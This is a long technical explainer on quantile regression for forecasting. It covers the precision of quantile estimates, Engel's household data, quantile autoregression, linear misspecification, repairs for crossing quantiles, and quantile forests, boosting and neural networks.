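In a single sample of n observations without covariates, the share that falls below the true τ-quantile has variance τ(1 − τ)/n. Dividing an error in that share by f, the probability density at the quantile, converts it into an error in the units of the data. The variance of the estimated quantile is therefore about τ(1 − τ)/(nf²). It is larger when f is small because the quantile must move further to take in another 1% of the probability.

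Regression adds a matrix. If the errors are independent and identically distributed, the coefficients are approximately normal in large samples, with variance

τ(1 − τ)/f² × (XᵀX)⁻¹,

where X is the table of covariates with one row per observation and a column of ones for the intercept, and f is the density of the errors at their τ-quantile. Least squares has the same formula with the variance of the errors in place of τ(1 − τ)/f², so we can compare the two factors directly. With standard normal errors, the factor for least squares is 1.

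| Estimate | Factor | Standard error with 1,000 observations and a standard deviation of 10 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1 | 0.32 |
| Median | 1.57 | 0.40 |
| 0.9-quantile | 2.92 | 0.54 |
| 0.99-quantile | 13.9 | 1.18 |

The last column is for a single sample without covariates. Estimating the 0.99-quantile as precisely as the mean takes almost fourteen times as much data, partly because the method doesn't assume a shape for the distribution. A forecaster who knows that the data are normal can estimate the 0.99-quantile as the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations, which takes only about 3.7 times as much data as estimating the mean. If the data aren't normal, that estimate is wrong however large the sample.

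Whether the median is a more precise estimator than the mean depends on the error distribution. When errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, the median's variance is half that of least squares. Bassett and Koenker also proposed estimators for the linear model that were about as efficient as least squares under normal errors and substantially more efficient under a wide class of other distributions.

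In practice the density f is unknown, so software has to estimate it from the fit, for example by dividing the difference between two nearby quantile levels by the distance between their fitted quantiles. The choice of levels can have a large effect, as an example in the next subsection shows. When the spread changes with the covariates, so does the density, and the simple formula no longer holds. A more general formula weights each observation by its own density, while bootstrap methods avoid the formula by refitting the model on resampled data.

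### Engel's households

The standard example of changing spread is a data set that the statistician Ernst Engel published in 1857. It gives the annual income and food spending, in francs, of 235 working-class Belgian households, according to *Engel (1857) food expenditure data* in the Python statistics library statsmodels. The library's replication of Koenker and Hallock's analysis produces these lines.

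| Level | Intercept | Slope | Food spending at income 500 | Food spending at income 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 124.9 | 0.343 | 297 | 812 |
| 0.25 | 95.5 | 0.474 | 333 | 1,044 |
| 0.5 | 81.5 | 0.560 | 362 | 1,202 |
| 0.75 | 62.4 | 0.644 | 384 | 1,350 |
| 0.95 | 64.1 | 0.709 | 419 | 1,482 |

The slope at the 0.95 level is twice the slope at 0.05. This difference is much too large to be chance, since Koenker reports confidence intervals of 0.674 to 0.734 for the first slope and 0.343 to 0.390 for the second. If income only shifted the distribution of food spending up or down, all five lines would have the same slope apart from sampling error. The distribution also widens as income rises, and the 90% interval is about 122 francs wide for a household with an income of 500 francs and 671 francs wide for one with 2,000.

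The lines compare the distributions of food spending at different incomes, so the slope of 0.709 doesn't show how much of an extra franc a household with high food spending would spend on food. A household at the 0.95 level now might be at another level if its income rose.

The least-squares slope is 0.485, well below the median slope. Two households with high incomes and unusually low food spending flatten the line and raise its intercept to 147.5, above the intercept of every quantile line in the table. At an income of 400 francs, the least-squares line predicts average food spending of about 342 francs, but the fitted 0.85-quantile is only 323. The quantile estimates therefore imply that more than 85% of households with that income spend less than the predicted average.

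One problem with the quantile lines is that lines with different slopes must cross somewhere. Here the 0.05 and 0.95 lines cross at an income of about 166 francs, which is lower than any income in the data. According to Koenker, taking logarithms of both variables removes most of the change in spread, although some asymmetry remains. Because of equivariance, a forecaster who prefers the logarithmic model can convert its quantiles back to francs.

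The standard errors for Engel's data also depend on how the software estimates the density. R and statsmodels both estimate a median slope of 0.560, but R gives a standard error of 0.028 with one of its options, while statsmodels gives 0.013 by default.

### Past values as covariates

To forecast a time series, we can use its own past values as covariates. The ordinary autoregression does this for the mean, and older versions for quantiles assumed that the past shifts the whole distribution without changing its shape. In 2006 Koenker and Xiao, in *Quantile autoregression*, let every coefficient differ by level. With one lag, the model is

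τ-quantile of y_t = θ₀(τ) + θ₁(τ) × y_{t−1}.

Estimation is the same as before, with yesterday's value in place of the discount.

The model can also generate data by drawing a random number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and setting y_t = θ₀(U) + θ₁(U) × y_{t−1}. A draw of 0.9 gives the 0.9-quantile for that period, so the same draw determines both where y_t falls in its conditional distribution and how strongly it depends on the previous value. In one of the paper's simulations, θ₁(U) is 0.85 + 0.25U, which is above 1 for 40% of the draws. A fixed coefficient above 1 would make the series grow without bound, but this series is stable in the long run because the average of the squared coefficient is about 0.96, below the required limit of 1.

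Koenker and Xiao fitted a version with several lags to 699 weeks of US petrol prices, from August 1990 to February 2004. The coefficient measuring the price's persistence was 0.948 at the 0.1 level, 0.996 at the median and 1.047 at the 0.9 level. So the price tended to return to its usual level in weeks when it came out low relative to expectations, but not when it came out high. The coefficients for quarterly US unemployment varied less, from 0.908 to 0.967. For both series, tests rejected the hypothesis that the coefficient is the same at all levels.

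Those tests also need an estimate of the density, and their error rates can depend heavily on the spacing between the levels used for it. In the paper's simulations with 100 observations, a test that should wrongly reject a constant coefficient 5% of the time did so in about 29% of cases with one standard spacing and about 5% with another. For its analysis of the series, the paper uses settings that had worked reasonably well in the simulations. The results describe how the series behaved in the past, and the paper does not compare forecasts with those of a simpler model. It also treats the linear model as a local approximation, since lines with different slopes must cross for some past values.

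### Forecasting several periods ahead

A forecaster can use an ordinary autoregression to predict the mean two days ahead by predicting tomorrow's mean, putting it into the equation as though it had happened and predicting again. This works because the average of tomorrow's conditional averages is the overall average, but quantiles do not average in this way.

Suppose demand today is 100 units, and each day's demand is the previous day's plus an independent, normally distributed change with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The 0.9-quantile for tomorrow is 112.8. The daily changes partly cancel, so the total change over two days has a standard deviation of 14.1 rather than 20, and the 0.9-quantile for the day after tomorrow is 118.1. If we instead treat tomorrow's 0.9-quantile as observed demand and forecast from it, we assume a 0.9-quantile increase on both days. This gives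 125.6, which is the 0.965-quantile. After seven steps, this method gives 189.7, while the correct 0.9-quantile is 133.9.

The usual solution is the direct method, which fits a separate regression for each horizon. For a forecast seven days ahead, the outcome is demand on day t + 7, and the covariates are whatever the forecaster knows on day t. That can include the planned price and the weekday of day t + 7, but not demand on day t + 6. Minimizing the pinball loss then gives the right quantile for that horizon without any assumption about the days between. A shop that wants nine levels for each of the next 28 days needs 252 regressions, which a computer can fit quickly. But the regressions are fitted separately, so their coefficients may be inconsistent with one another. Also, a linear equation that is exact one day ahead is generally only approximate two days ahead, because the coefficients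 in a quantile autoregression are themselves random.

Separate forecasts for each day also don't show how demand on different days is related. If demand on seven days is independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 each day, the seven 0.9-quantiles add up to about 790 units, while the 0.9-quantile of the week's total is about 734. A shop that orders once a week should therefore use the weekly total as the outcome in its regression.

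The alternative to the direct method is simulation. Unlike quantiles, simulated values can safely be fed back into the model. In Koenker and Xiao's method, a forecaster draws a random quantile level for tomorrow, computes tomorrow's value at that level, uses that value to simulate the day after, and repeats the whole path thousands of times. The 0.9-quantile forecast for each day is the 0.9-quantile of that day's simulated values, and the same paths give the weekly total. The method requires coefficients at many levels, including the extreme ones that are hardest to estimate, and quantile lines that do not cross at the simulated values. Errors in the one-day model also carry forward from step to step. Simulation can use the data more efficiently when the model is well specified and there is little data, but the direct method is safer when the forecaster doubts the one-day model.

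## What are the limits of a linear specification?

Linear quantile regression recovers the true conditional quantiles only if each is a weighted sum of the chosen covariates. This holds, for example, when demand is a + bx plus noise whose distribution does not depend on x. A change in x then shifts the whole distribution without changing its spread. The τ-quantile is the line a + bx plus the τ-quantile of the noise, so the lines for different levels are parallel.

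It also holds when the spread is itself linear in the covariates. Let demand be a + bx + (c + dx)e, where the noise e does not depend on x and c + dx is positive. If z is the τ-quantile of e, the τ-quantile of demand is

(a + cz) + (b + dz)x,

which is a straight line at every level. If d is positive, the slope rises with the level, as it did for Engel's households. All these lines meet at the value of x where c + dx is zero, so the model cannot describe demand beyond that point.

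A quantile regression with a separate indicator for every combination of weekday and season is still linear. It cannot be misspecified in those covariates, because it estimates a separate quantile for each group.

Many ordinary situations fit none of these cases. If a shop's customers buy independently of one another, the standard deviation of demand grows with the square root of the number of customers. A shop with average demand of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10 has a 0.9-quantile about 13 units above the average. With four times as many customers, the average rises to 400, but the 0.9-quantile is only about 26 units above it. The 0.9-quantile is therefore a curved function of the number of customers, even though the average is linear. Effects that level off, or that depend on a second covariate, also break the linearity assumption.

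### A straight line through curved quantiles

Suppose a shop offers a discount of 0, 1 or 2 euros equally often. Demand is uniform between 10 and 20 units with no discount, between 12 and 22 with 1 euro off, and between 17 and 27 with 2 euros off. The true 0.8-quantile rises by 2 units for the first euro and by 5 for the second, so no straight line can match it.

| Discount (euros) | Range of demand | True 0.8-quantile | Best line | Coverage of the line |
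| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 to 20 | 18 | 17.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 12 to 22 | 20 | 21 | 90% |
| 2 | 17 to 27 | 25 | 24.5 | 75% |

No other line has a lower expected loss. The derivative of the expected loss, F(q) − τ, is −0.05, 0.10 and −0.05 at the three discounts. These values sum to zero, so raising the whole line has no first-order effect on the expected loss. Tilting the line weights each value by its discount, and the weighted sum is also zero (0.10 × 1 − 0.05 × 2). Because the loss is convex, these two conditions are enough to make the line optimal.

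Because of these two conditions, average coverage is exactly 80% and coverage has no linear trend in the discount, so a forecaster who checks either will find nothing wrong. Expected pinball loss helps little, since it is 0.825 for the line and 0.8 for the true quantiles, a difference of 3%. But a shop that stocks the forecast amount runs short on a quarter of the days with no discount and on only a tenth of the days with a one-euro discount. To find the problem, the forecaster has to compute coverage separately for each discount, or for bands of values if the covariate is continuous.

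The 80% average also depends on the mix of days. Even with no change in customers' behaviour, coverage would rise to 90% if the shop offered one euro off every day and fall to 75% if it dropped the one-euro discount.

### What the best line approximates

When the true mean is curved, least squares still finds the line closest to it in average squared distance. Angrist, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2004) proved a similar result for quantile regression in *Quantile Regression under Misspecification, with an Application to the U.S. Wage Structure*, except that the squared distances are weighted.

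Let Δ be the gap between the line and the true quantile at some value of the covariates. Because F rises at a rate equal to the density f, the excess loss there (the area between F and τ) is

Δ² × ∫₀¹ (1 − u) f(true quantile + uΔ) du.

The integral is a weight that averages the density between the true quantile and the line, with more emphasis near the true quantile. For a small gap, it is about half the density at the true quantile. The best line minimises the average of Δ² times this weight over all the days.

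In the example the density is 0.1 at every discount, so the weights are equal and the best line is the least-squares line fitted to 18, 20 and 25. If demand on two-euro days were uniform from 9 to 29 instead of from 17 to 27, the 0.8-quantile would still be 25, but the density, and so the weight, would halve. The best line would then be about 17.6, 20.9 and 24.1, missing the two-euro quantile by 0.9 units instead of 0.5. A linear fit therefore gives the least weight to the discounts where outcomes are most spread out, which is often where a forecaster most needs the upper quantiles.

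Angrist and his co-authors examined the linear approximation in US census data on the weekly wages of US-born men aged 40 to 49, with 65,023 men in the 1980 sample and more in 1990 and 2000. The samples were large enough to compute wage quantiles directly for men with the same schooling, experience and race, and compare them with a linear fit. The average gap between the 0.9- and 0.1-quantiles of log wages rose from 1.2 in 1980 to about 1.35 in 1990 and 1.43 in 2000. A man at the 0.9 level therefore earned about 3.3 times as much as a man at the 0.1 level in 1980 and about 4.2 times as much in 2000. The linear fits reproduced the average gaps almost perfectly but were less accurate within particular schooling groups, as in the shop example.

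Assuming that the linear model is correct can also overstate the precision of the coefficients. For the effect of schooling across all quantile levels, confidence bands that made this assumption were 23% to 32% narrower than bands that allowed for misspecification.

### Extrapolation

The approximation result covers only the covariate values in the data. For a discount of three euros, the shop's line gives 28 units, and the true quantile there could be almost anything:

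- If the steps keep growing, from 2 to 5 to 8 units, the 0.8-quantile is 33 and the coverage of the forecast is 30%.
- If the last step of 5 units repeats, the quantile is 30 and the coverage is 60%.
- If demand stops responding to the discount, it never exceeds 27 and the coverage is 100%.

All of these fit the data equally well. More days with discounts of 0, 1 and 2 euros would shrink the standard error at 3 euros without improving the forecast. Extrapolation is also routine in time series, because a growing business keeps reaching sales levels it has not recorded before. The easiest precaution is to flag every forecast whose covariates lie outside the range used for fitting.

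### Curves, interactions and penalties

The model has to be linear only in its coefficients, so a forecaster can often repair curvature by constructing more covariates. A linear spline adds a covariate that stays at zero up to a chosen point, called a knot, and then rises by one for each unit. With a knot at one euro, the formula

18 + 2x + 3 × max(x − 1, 0)

gives 18, 20 and 25, the true quantiles. Other splines join curved pieces instead of straight ones.

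Suppose a one-euro discount adds 5 units to the 0.9-quantile on weekdays and 20 on Saturdays. A model containing only the discount and a Saturday indicator must use the same discount slope for both. Adding their interaction, which is the product of the two covariates, allows the slopes to differ. Koenker thinks econometricians studying treatment effects have neglected interactions.

A third option is to transform the outcome. The Box-Cox family, (y^λ − 1)/λ, is linear at λ = 1 and approaches the logarithm as λ goes to zero, and the forecaster can estimate λ along with the coefficients. According to Koenker's survey, the existing estimators are sensitive to how much the density of the outcome varies between cases. Transforming back to the original units can also fail for some covariate values.

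With enough added covariates, the model starts to fit noise, so forecasters often add a complexity penalty to the pinball loss. The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. A total variation penalty on the slope penalizes every bend, so the fitted curve bends only where this reduces the pinball loss enough to offset the penalty. Both penalties consist of absolute values, which can be split into positive and negative parts as the residuals were, so the problem is still a linear program. Koenker and two co-authors proposed the total variation penalty in 1994 largely for this reason.

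There is less agreement on how strong the penalty should be, and Koenker saw no consensus in 2017. He had earlier recommended measuring a model's size by the number of observations its fitted curve passes through exactly. A forecaster can also hold back the most recent data and choose the penalty that gives the lowest pinball loss on it, which at least measures forecast accuracy.

These remedies require the forecaster to guess where the knots and interactions belong, whereas decision trees and neural networks learn them from the data. The remedies also don't solve extrapolation. For example, the last piece of a linear spline continues in a straight line past the last observation.

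### Why quantile lines cross

Quantile lines fitted separately at different levels can cross. For example, the lines 10 + 0.2x for τ = 0.1 and 5 + x for τ = 0.9 cross at x = 6.25. At x = 5, the 0.1-quantile is 11 and the 0.9-quantile is 10. Demand would then have a 90% chance of being at most 10 but only a 10% chance of being at most 11, which leaves a probability of −80% for the values in between. No distribution has these quantiles, so the forecast is incoherent.

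Crossing cannot happen at the average of the covariates. For the same forecast q and outcome y, the pinball loss at a higher level τ₂ equals the loss at a lower level τ₁ plus (τ₂ − τ₁)(y − q). Summed over the sample, this extra term falls as the average fitted value rises. The τ₁ line already minimises the τ₁ loss, so the τ₂ line can be the best fit at τ₂ only if its extra term is no larger than the τ₁ line's, which means its average fitted value is at least as high. In a linear model, the average fitted value is the fitted value at the average covariates, so the two lines are in the right order there. A forecaster should look for crossing first at the edges of the data.

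One cause of crossing is estimation error. *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk* (2026) proves that the probability of crossing goes to zero as the estimates become more precise, provided that a positive margin separates the true quantiles at neighbouring levels. These margins are tiny when there are many levels. Chang (2025), in *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression*, uses 100 levels to measure pupils' progress and reports that crossing can affect more than 80% of observations, counting any observation with at least one pair of neighbouring levels in the wrong order.

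The other cause of crossing is misspecification. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2007) points out that the quantile curves of a linear specification can cross even with unlimited data if the covariates range widely and the model includes too few transformations of them. The paper treats such crossing as an obvious sign of a wrong specification and recommends a more flexible one.

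### Sorting

The simplest way to fix crossed quantile forecasts is to sort each day's forecasts in ascending order. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing-Free Probabilistic K-Line Forecasts Without Retraining*, give the example of forecasts of 95, 105 and 100 for a share price at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Sorting turns them into 95, 100 and 105.

Sorting never raises the pinball loss summed over levels. To prove this, let a be the forecast at level τ₁ and b the forecast at a higher level τ₂, with a above b. For any outcome y, moving from level τ₁ to level τ₂ adds (τ₂ − τ₁)(y − q) to the loss of a forecast q. Swapping the two forecasts moves a up to τ₂ and b down to τ₁, so the summed loss changes by

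(τ₂ − τ₁)(y − a) − (τ₂ − τ₁)(y − b) = −(τ₂ − τ₁)(a − b).

This is negative and does not depend on y. Any list can be sorted by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and each swap lowers the sum, so the sorted list has the lower loss. In the example, one swap lowers the loss by 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, whatever the price turns out to be. Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021) proved the result using the same kind of swaps in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*.

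They also proved it for isotonic projection, which finds the closest list in ascending order by replacing each out-of-order group with its average. Another repair, the cumulative maximum, raises each forecast to the highest value at any lower level. The table gives the summed loss for three possible prices.

| Forecasts at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 | Price of 90 | Price of 102.5 | Price of 120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
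| Original: 95, 105, 100 | 13 | 4.25 | 28 |
| Sorted: 95, 100, 105 | 11 | 2.25 | 26 |
| Projection: 95, 102.5, 102.5 | 12 | 0.75 | 27 |
| Cumulative maximum: 95, 105, 105 | 13.5 | 2.25 | 23.5 |

The cumulative maximum can make the loss worse, as it does at a price of 90. Projection always helps here, but it gives two levels the same forecast, which implies a 40% chance that the price is exactly 102.5. Chernozhukov and his co-authors prefer sorting because quantiles usually rise steeply with the level, while averaging suits functions with flat stretches. In a numerical example modelled on Vietnam veterans' earnings data, sorting did significantly better.

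They also prove that sorting never moves the forecasts further from the true quantiles, whether one sums the absolute errors, the squared errors or any higher power. If the true quantiles were 95, 105 and 110, the absolute errors would sum to 10 both before and after sorting, while the sum of squared errors would fall from 100 to 50. When the lines that an unlimited sample would produce are in the right order, sorting leaves the large-sample distribution of the estimates unchanged to first order, so the usual standard errors and bootstrap intervals remain valid. When those lines cross, the sorted and original curves converge to different limits. A rough test of the specification is therefore to reject the model if the sorted curve leaves the confidence region around the original curve anywhere.

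The guarantee that sorting never raises the loss applies to the unweighted sum over levels. Kim, Mahoney and colleagues (2026) show in *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* that it can fail if the levels have different weights. For two levels, α and a higher level β, sorting is safe for every outcome exactly when the weight on β divided by the weight on α is between α/β and (1 − α)/(1 − β). For the median and the 0.9-quantile, this range is 0.56 to 5. If the 0.9 level had six times the weight of the median, and the forecasts were 105 for the median and 100 for the 0.9-quantile, sorting them would raise the weighted loss from 2.5 to 3 when the price was 100. The paper also proves that sorting is safe for the other consistent scores for quantiles, such as the logarithmic score, as long as the same function g applies at every level.

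### Fitting all levels together

A forecaster can avoid repairing the forecasts afterwards by fitting all the levels at once and requiring the fitted values to be in order. Bondell and colleagues proposed a standard version of this in 2010. Requiring order at each observation is simple but doesn't guarantee it at new covariate values. A linear model needs only one condition for each pair of neighbouring levels. If each covariate is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the gap between the two lines is d₀ + d₁x₁ + … + d_k x_k. This gap is smallest when every covariate with a negative d is at 1 and the others are at 0, so the lines are in order over the whole range if and only if d₀ plus the sum of the negative d's is at least zero. *A Roof Over Risk* (2026) uses constraints of this type to model the risk of falling house prices in Hungary.

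*A Roof Over Risk* cites a 2024 result that the constraints are equivalent to shrinking the differences between coefficients at neighbouring quantile levels. This can make noisy estimates more stable and help identify which covariates have the same effect on the whole distribution. Several Bayesian methods start from the same idea. *Joint Quantile Shrinkage* (2025) uses a prior that links the levels, and measures crossing by the share of fitted quantiles that sorting would change. This share helps anyone who sorts forecasts distinguish a model with occasional errors from one that is wrong almost everywhere.

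Joint fitting takes more computation. Chang's application has 70,000 pupils and 100 quantile levels, so requiring the quantiles to be in order for each pupil creates nearly 7 million constraints. The time for a standard linear program grows with the cube of the number of observations times the number of levels. Chang replaces the linear program with gradient-based optimisation and fits the model in five to ten minutes.

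In Chang's simulation, with 3,000 observations and known true quantiles, the joint fit was less accurate than separate fits followed by sorting. Its root mean squared error was 3.56 points, against 1.12 for the separate fits, and the ranges over 20 repetitions did not overlap. Chang calls the difference negligible because the measurement error of school tests is 10 to 15 points, but the joint fit's error is still about three times as large. The true quantiles satisfy the constraints, so the constraints themselves should not add this much error, and the approximate optimisation is probably the cause. The result is therefore a reason to doubt this implementation more than joint fitting in general. Fakoor and his co-authors note that the constraints may improve accuracy over sorting for small problems, where an exact linear program is practical.

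### Models that cannot cross

Some models are built to keep the quantiles in order. In 1997 Xuming He proposed fitting one function for the centre of the distribution and another for its spread, so that each quantile is the centre plus a constant times the spread. The constants rise with the quantile level, so the quantiles cannot cross while the spread is positive. This works well when the distribution has the same shape everywhere, but Chernozhukov and his co-authors note that in many data sets it does not.

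A more flexible construction starts from one quantile, such as the lowest, and adds a non-negative amount to reach each higher level. The amount can be the absolute value or the exponential of a number that the model produces. The order then holds for every input, including inputs outside the data. In a simple version for linear models, the intercept and every slope are at least as high at each level as at the one below, so the lines cannot cross if no covariate is ever negative. This condition is stricter than necessary. Engel's lines violate it because their intercepts mostly fall as the level rises, yet the 0.05 and 0.95 lines do not cross within the data.

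Covariates that can be negative, such as past values in an autoregression, need a transformation before ordered coefficients can prevent quantile crossing. In *Quantile Vector Autoregression without Crossing*, Ando, Hoshino and Tsay (2026) forecast several series from one another's past values, which they map onto a simplex so that they become non-negative weights that add up to one. Each fitted quantile is then a weighted average of the coefficients, so the quantiles do not cross if no coefficient decreases as the quantile level rises.

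With non-negative increments, an error in one quantile carries over to every quantile built on it. Yu and his co-authors compared them with the repairs by forecasting nine quantiles of the daily opening, highest, lowest and closing prices of 12 shares. A neural network with unconstrained outputs had at least one crossing on 88% of test days. Its average pinball loss was 6.66 before any repair, 6.56 after sorting or projection and 6.57 after the cumulative maximum. A network rebuilt with non-negative increments scored 6.96, worse than the unrepaired network.

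The comparison favours the repairs, partly because they also forced the highest price to be at least as high as the opening and closing prices, and the lowest price to be no higher than either, which the 6.96 version did not. The rebuilt network also started from weights trained for direct forecasts and kept the same settings, so better tuning might have helped it. But the result fits the proof that sorting cannot make forecasts worse, whereas rebuilding a model can. Five of the eight pretrained forecasting models in the same study had no crossings. Three of those five compute their quantiles from simulated future paths, and quantiles of one set of simulated values are always in order.

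It can be hard to guess whether penalised quantile curves will cross. *An Exact Pointwise Characterization for Total Variation Denoising in Quantile Regression* (2026) proves that curves fitted separately at different quantile levels never cross if the penalty is on jumps between neighbouring fitted values, which produces flat steps. Curves fitted by second-order trend filtering, a related method that gives smoother results, can cross.

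### What sorting leaves unrepaired

Sorting puts the forecasts in order but does not identify which one was wrong. If the true quantiles were 95, 105 and 110, the original median forecast of 105 was correct and only the top forecast was too low. Sorting changes the median forecast to 100, so a user who needs only the median is worse off, even though the total loss over the three levels has fallen.

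Sorting also leaves the specification unchanged. For the earlier lines 10 + 0.2x and 5 + x, sorting produces an 80% interval from 10 to 11 at x = 5. At x = 6.5 the lines are already in order, so sorting does nothing and the interval runs from 11.3 to 11.5. If demand really varies by several units, both intervals are far too narrow, and no check for crossing would flag the second. Forecasts close to a crossing point are therefore as suspect as those beyond it.

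Sorting can even make correct coverage wrong. Suppose demand is 50 units on each of ten days. The 0.4-quantile forecast is 55 on the first four days and 45 on the other six, and the 0.6-quantile forecast is 45 on the first four days and 55 on the other six. Demand is at or below the 0.4 forecast on four days out of ten and at or below the 0.6 forecast on six, so both have the right coverage. But the forecasts cross on the first four days, and after sorting, the lower one is 45 every day and the upper one is 55 every day. Their coverage is now 0% and 100% instead of 40% and 60%. The pinball loss has fallen, as the proof guarantees, and the average coverage over the two levels is still 50%, because sorting never changes how many of a day's forecasts are at or above the outcome.

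Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, prove that this can happen when an automatic method corrects the coverage of each quantile level separately after every outcome. Projection has the same problem. Such separate corrections often produce crossings in practice. On forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in US states, they did so at 87% of time steps on average. The paper's own method puts the forecasts in order before issuing them and bases the next correction on the coverage of the issued forecasts.

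## How do trees and neural networks estimate quantiles?

A linear quantile regression bends only where the forecaster has placed a knot, whereas in a decision tree the data determine where the forecast changes. A tree repeatedly splits past cases using simple tests, such as whether the discount is above 1.5 euros, until the groups, called leaves, are small. A single tree is unstable because a few different observations can change its early splits and everything below them. A random forest therefore grows hundreds of trees, each on a random resample of the data and with a random selection of covariates considered at every split. To forecast the mean, it averages the outcomes in the leaf that the new case falls into in each tree, then averages the results over the trees.

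Nicolai Meinshausen's *Quantile Regression Forests* (2006) starts from the observation that this average discards most of the information in the leaves, where the outcomes also show how widely demand varied in similar cases.

### Quantile forests

In each tree, a past case gets a weight of 1 divided by the size of the leaf if it shares a leaf with the new case, and zero if it does not. Averaging over the trees gives each past case a single weight wᵢ, and these weights add up to one. The ordinary forest forecasts the mean as the sum of wᵢyᵢ. Meinshausen uses the same weights to estimate the conditional distribution:

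F(y | x) = sum of wᵢ over all past cases with yᵢ ≤ y.

The τ-quantile is then the smallest y for which F is at least τ, as in an ordinary sample.

For example, a forest could have three very small trees, which split at discounts of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 euros. For simplicity, each tree uses all five of the shop's days with discounts. The new day has a discount of 4 euros, so it falls on the upper side of every split.

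| Discount | Demand | Weight, split at 1.5 | Weight, split at 2.5 | Weight, split at 3.5 | Average weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 40 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 50 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.61 |

Demand values of 40 or less have a total weight of 0.28, and values of 50 or less have a total weight of 0.89. The median and the 0.75-quantile are therefore both 50, the 0.9-quantile is 100, and the mean forecast is about 53.

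A quantile regression forest is grown only once, whatever quantile levels the forecaster wants, and its quantiles cannot cross because they all come from one distribution. Meinshausen proved that the estimates converge to the true conditional quantiles if, as the dataset grows, each leaf holds more and more observations but a vanishing share of the total.

The method cannot forecast a value that has never occurred, so a growing business's upper quantiles cannot exceed its highest past sales. A discount of 10 euros would fall into the same leaves as one of 4 euros and get the same forecast. High quantiles are also hard to estimate. If the weight is spread evenly over 50 past days, the 0.99-quantile is the highest sales figure from those days.

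A less obvious weakness is that the standard forest chooses its splits to reduce the squared error of the mean. In the larger shop from earlier, quiet and busy days both had a mean of 200 and differed only in their spread. Splitting on the type of day barely reduces the squared error, so the forest may mix the two. The generalized random forests of Susan Athey, Julie Tibshirani and Stefan Wager (2019) deal with this by labelling each outcome by which quantiles of its group it lies between, and choosing splits that separate the labels.

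### Boosting, and why the leaves need resetting

Gradient boosting also combines many trees but grows them in sequence, each one correcting the forecasts so far. At every step, the algorithm computes for each past case the rate at which the loss falls as the forecast rises. For the pinball loss, this rate is τ if the outcome is above the forecast and −(1 − τ) if it is below. The algorithm then fits a small tree to these values and adds a fraction of the tree's output, set by the learning rate, to the forecast.

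On the shop's data at τ = 0.75, boosting starts from the overall 0.75-quantile, which is 50. It then assigns 0.75 to the day with demand of 100, −0.25 to the three days with demand below 50, and zero to the day with demand of exactly 50. The best single split of these values is at a discount of 1.5 euros. They average −0.25 on the two days with smaller discounts and about 0.17 on the three days with larger ones.

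These averages make poor corrections. With a learning rate of 0.1, the forecast for small discounts would drop from 50 to 49.975, although demand on those days was 20 and 30. The averages always lie between −0.25 and 0.75, whether the shop counts sales in units or in thousands of units, because they reflect only which side of the forecast each outcome was on.

The remedy is to keep the tree's groups but replace its values. Within each leaf, the algorithm computes the residuals (outcomes minus current forecasts) and sets the leaf's value to their τ-quantile. This is the single correction that lowers the leaf's loss the most, because the τ-quantile minimises the pinball loss. Below the split, the residuals are −20 and −30, with a 0.75-quantile of −20. Above it, they are 50, −10 and 0, with a 0.75-quantile of 50. At a learning rate of 0.1, the forecasts become 48 and 55. The summed loss falls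 from 52.5 to 50.25, whereas the tree's original averages would have lowered it only to 52.48.

Jerome Friedman's original gradient boosting paper (2001) set each leaf to the median of its residuals when minimizing absolute error. Modern libraries do the same with quantiles, partly because their usual method doesn't work for the pinball loss. That method divides the summed slopes of the loss by its summed curvature, but the pinball loss consists of two straight lines and has no curvature. LightGBM and XGBoost, two popular libraries, use a constant in place of the curvature when choosing splits, then reset the leaves to quantiles of the residuals.

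Boosting shares some of the forest's limits. Each leaf adds a constant, so the forecast is flat beyond the range of the training data. In a leaf with 20 residuals, LightGBM's default minimum, the 0.99-quantile is the largest residual. Forecasters also usually train a separate model for each quantile level, so the forecasts can cross and may need sorting.

To use boosted trees on a time series, the forecaster first has to turn the history into a table, with one row per day and columns for lagged sales, calendar features and covariates. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) point out in *t0*, a technical report on a family of pretrained forecasting models, that this table lets boosted trees use data on promotions or weather with no change to the algorithm. Most of the top entries in the M5 sales forecasting competition of 2020 used boosted trees.

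### Networks that output many quantiles at once

Under the direct method, a shop that wants nine quantiles for each of the next 28 days needs 252 separate linear regressions. A single neural network can produce all 252 numbers together. It passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and its last layer, the quantile head, has one output for each pair of day and level. Training lowers the average of the 252 pinball losses. Each output appears in only one term of that average, so a sufficiently flexible network can fit each quantile without making another worse. All the outputs share the layers below the head, so those layers can learn from every day and level at once.

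MQ-RNN, which Ruofeng Wen and colleagues at Amazon published in 2017, established this design for forecasting. A recurrent network reads the history one step at a time, updating an internal summary, and a decoder turns that summary into all the quantiles for all future steps. DeepAR, another Amazon model from the same year, instead outputs the parameters of a distribution for the next step, draws a value from it, feeds that value back in and repeats. MQ-RNN avoids both the repeated sampling and the need to choose a family of distributions. It also makes better use of long series, because during training it makes a forecast from every position in the history instead of only the last.

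The Temporal Fusion Transformer, which Bryan Lim and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps the quantile head and separates its inputs into fixed attributes (such as a shop's region), variables known only for the past and variables known for the future. It learns how much weight to give each covariate. An attention mechanism then lets the forecast for each future day draw directly on similar past days. In the original experiments, the model forecast the 0.1-, 0.5- and 0.9-quantiles.

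Models of this generation still had to be trained for each data set. The MQ models also fixed the number of covariates before training, so a shop that started recording the weather had to retrain its model to use that data.

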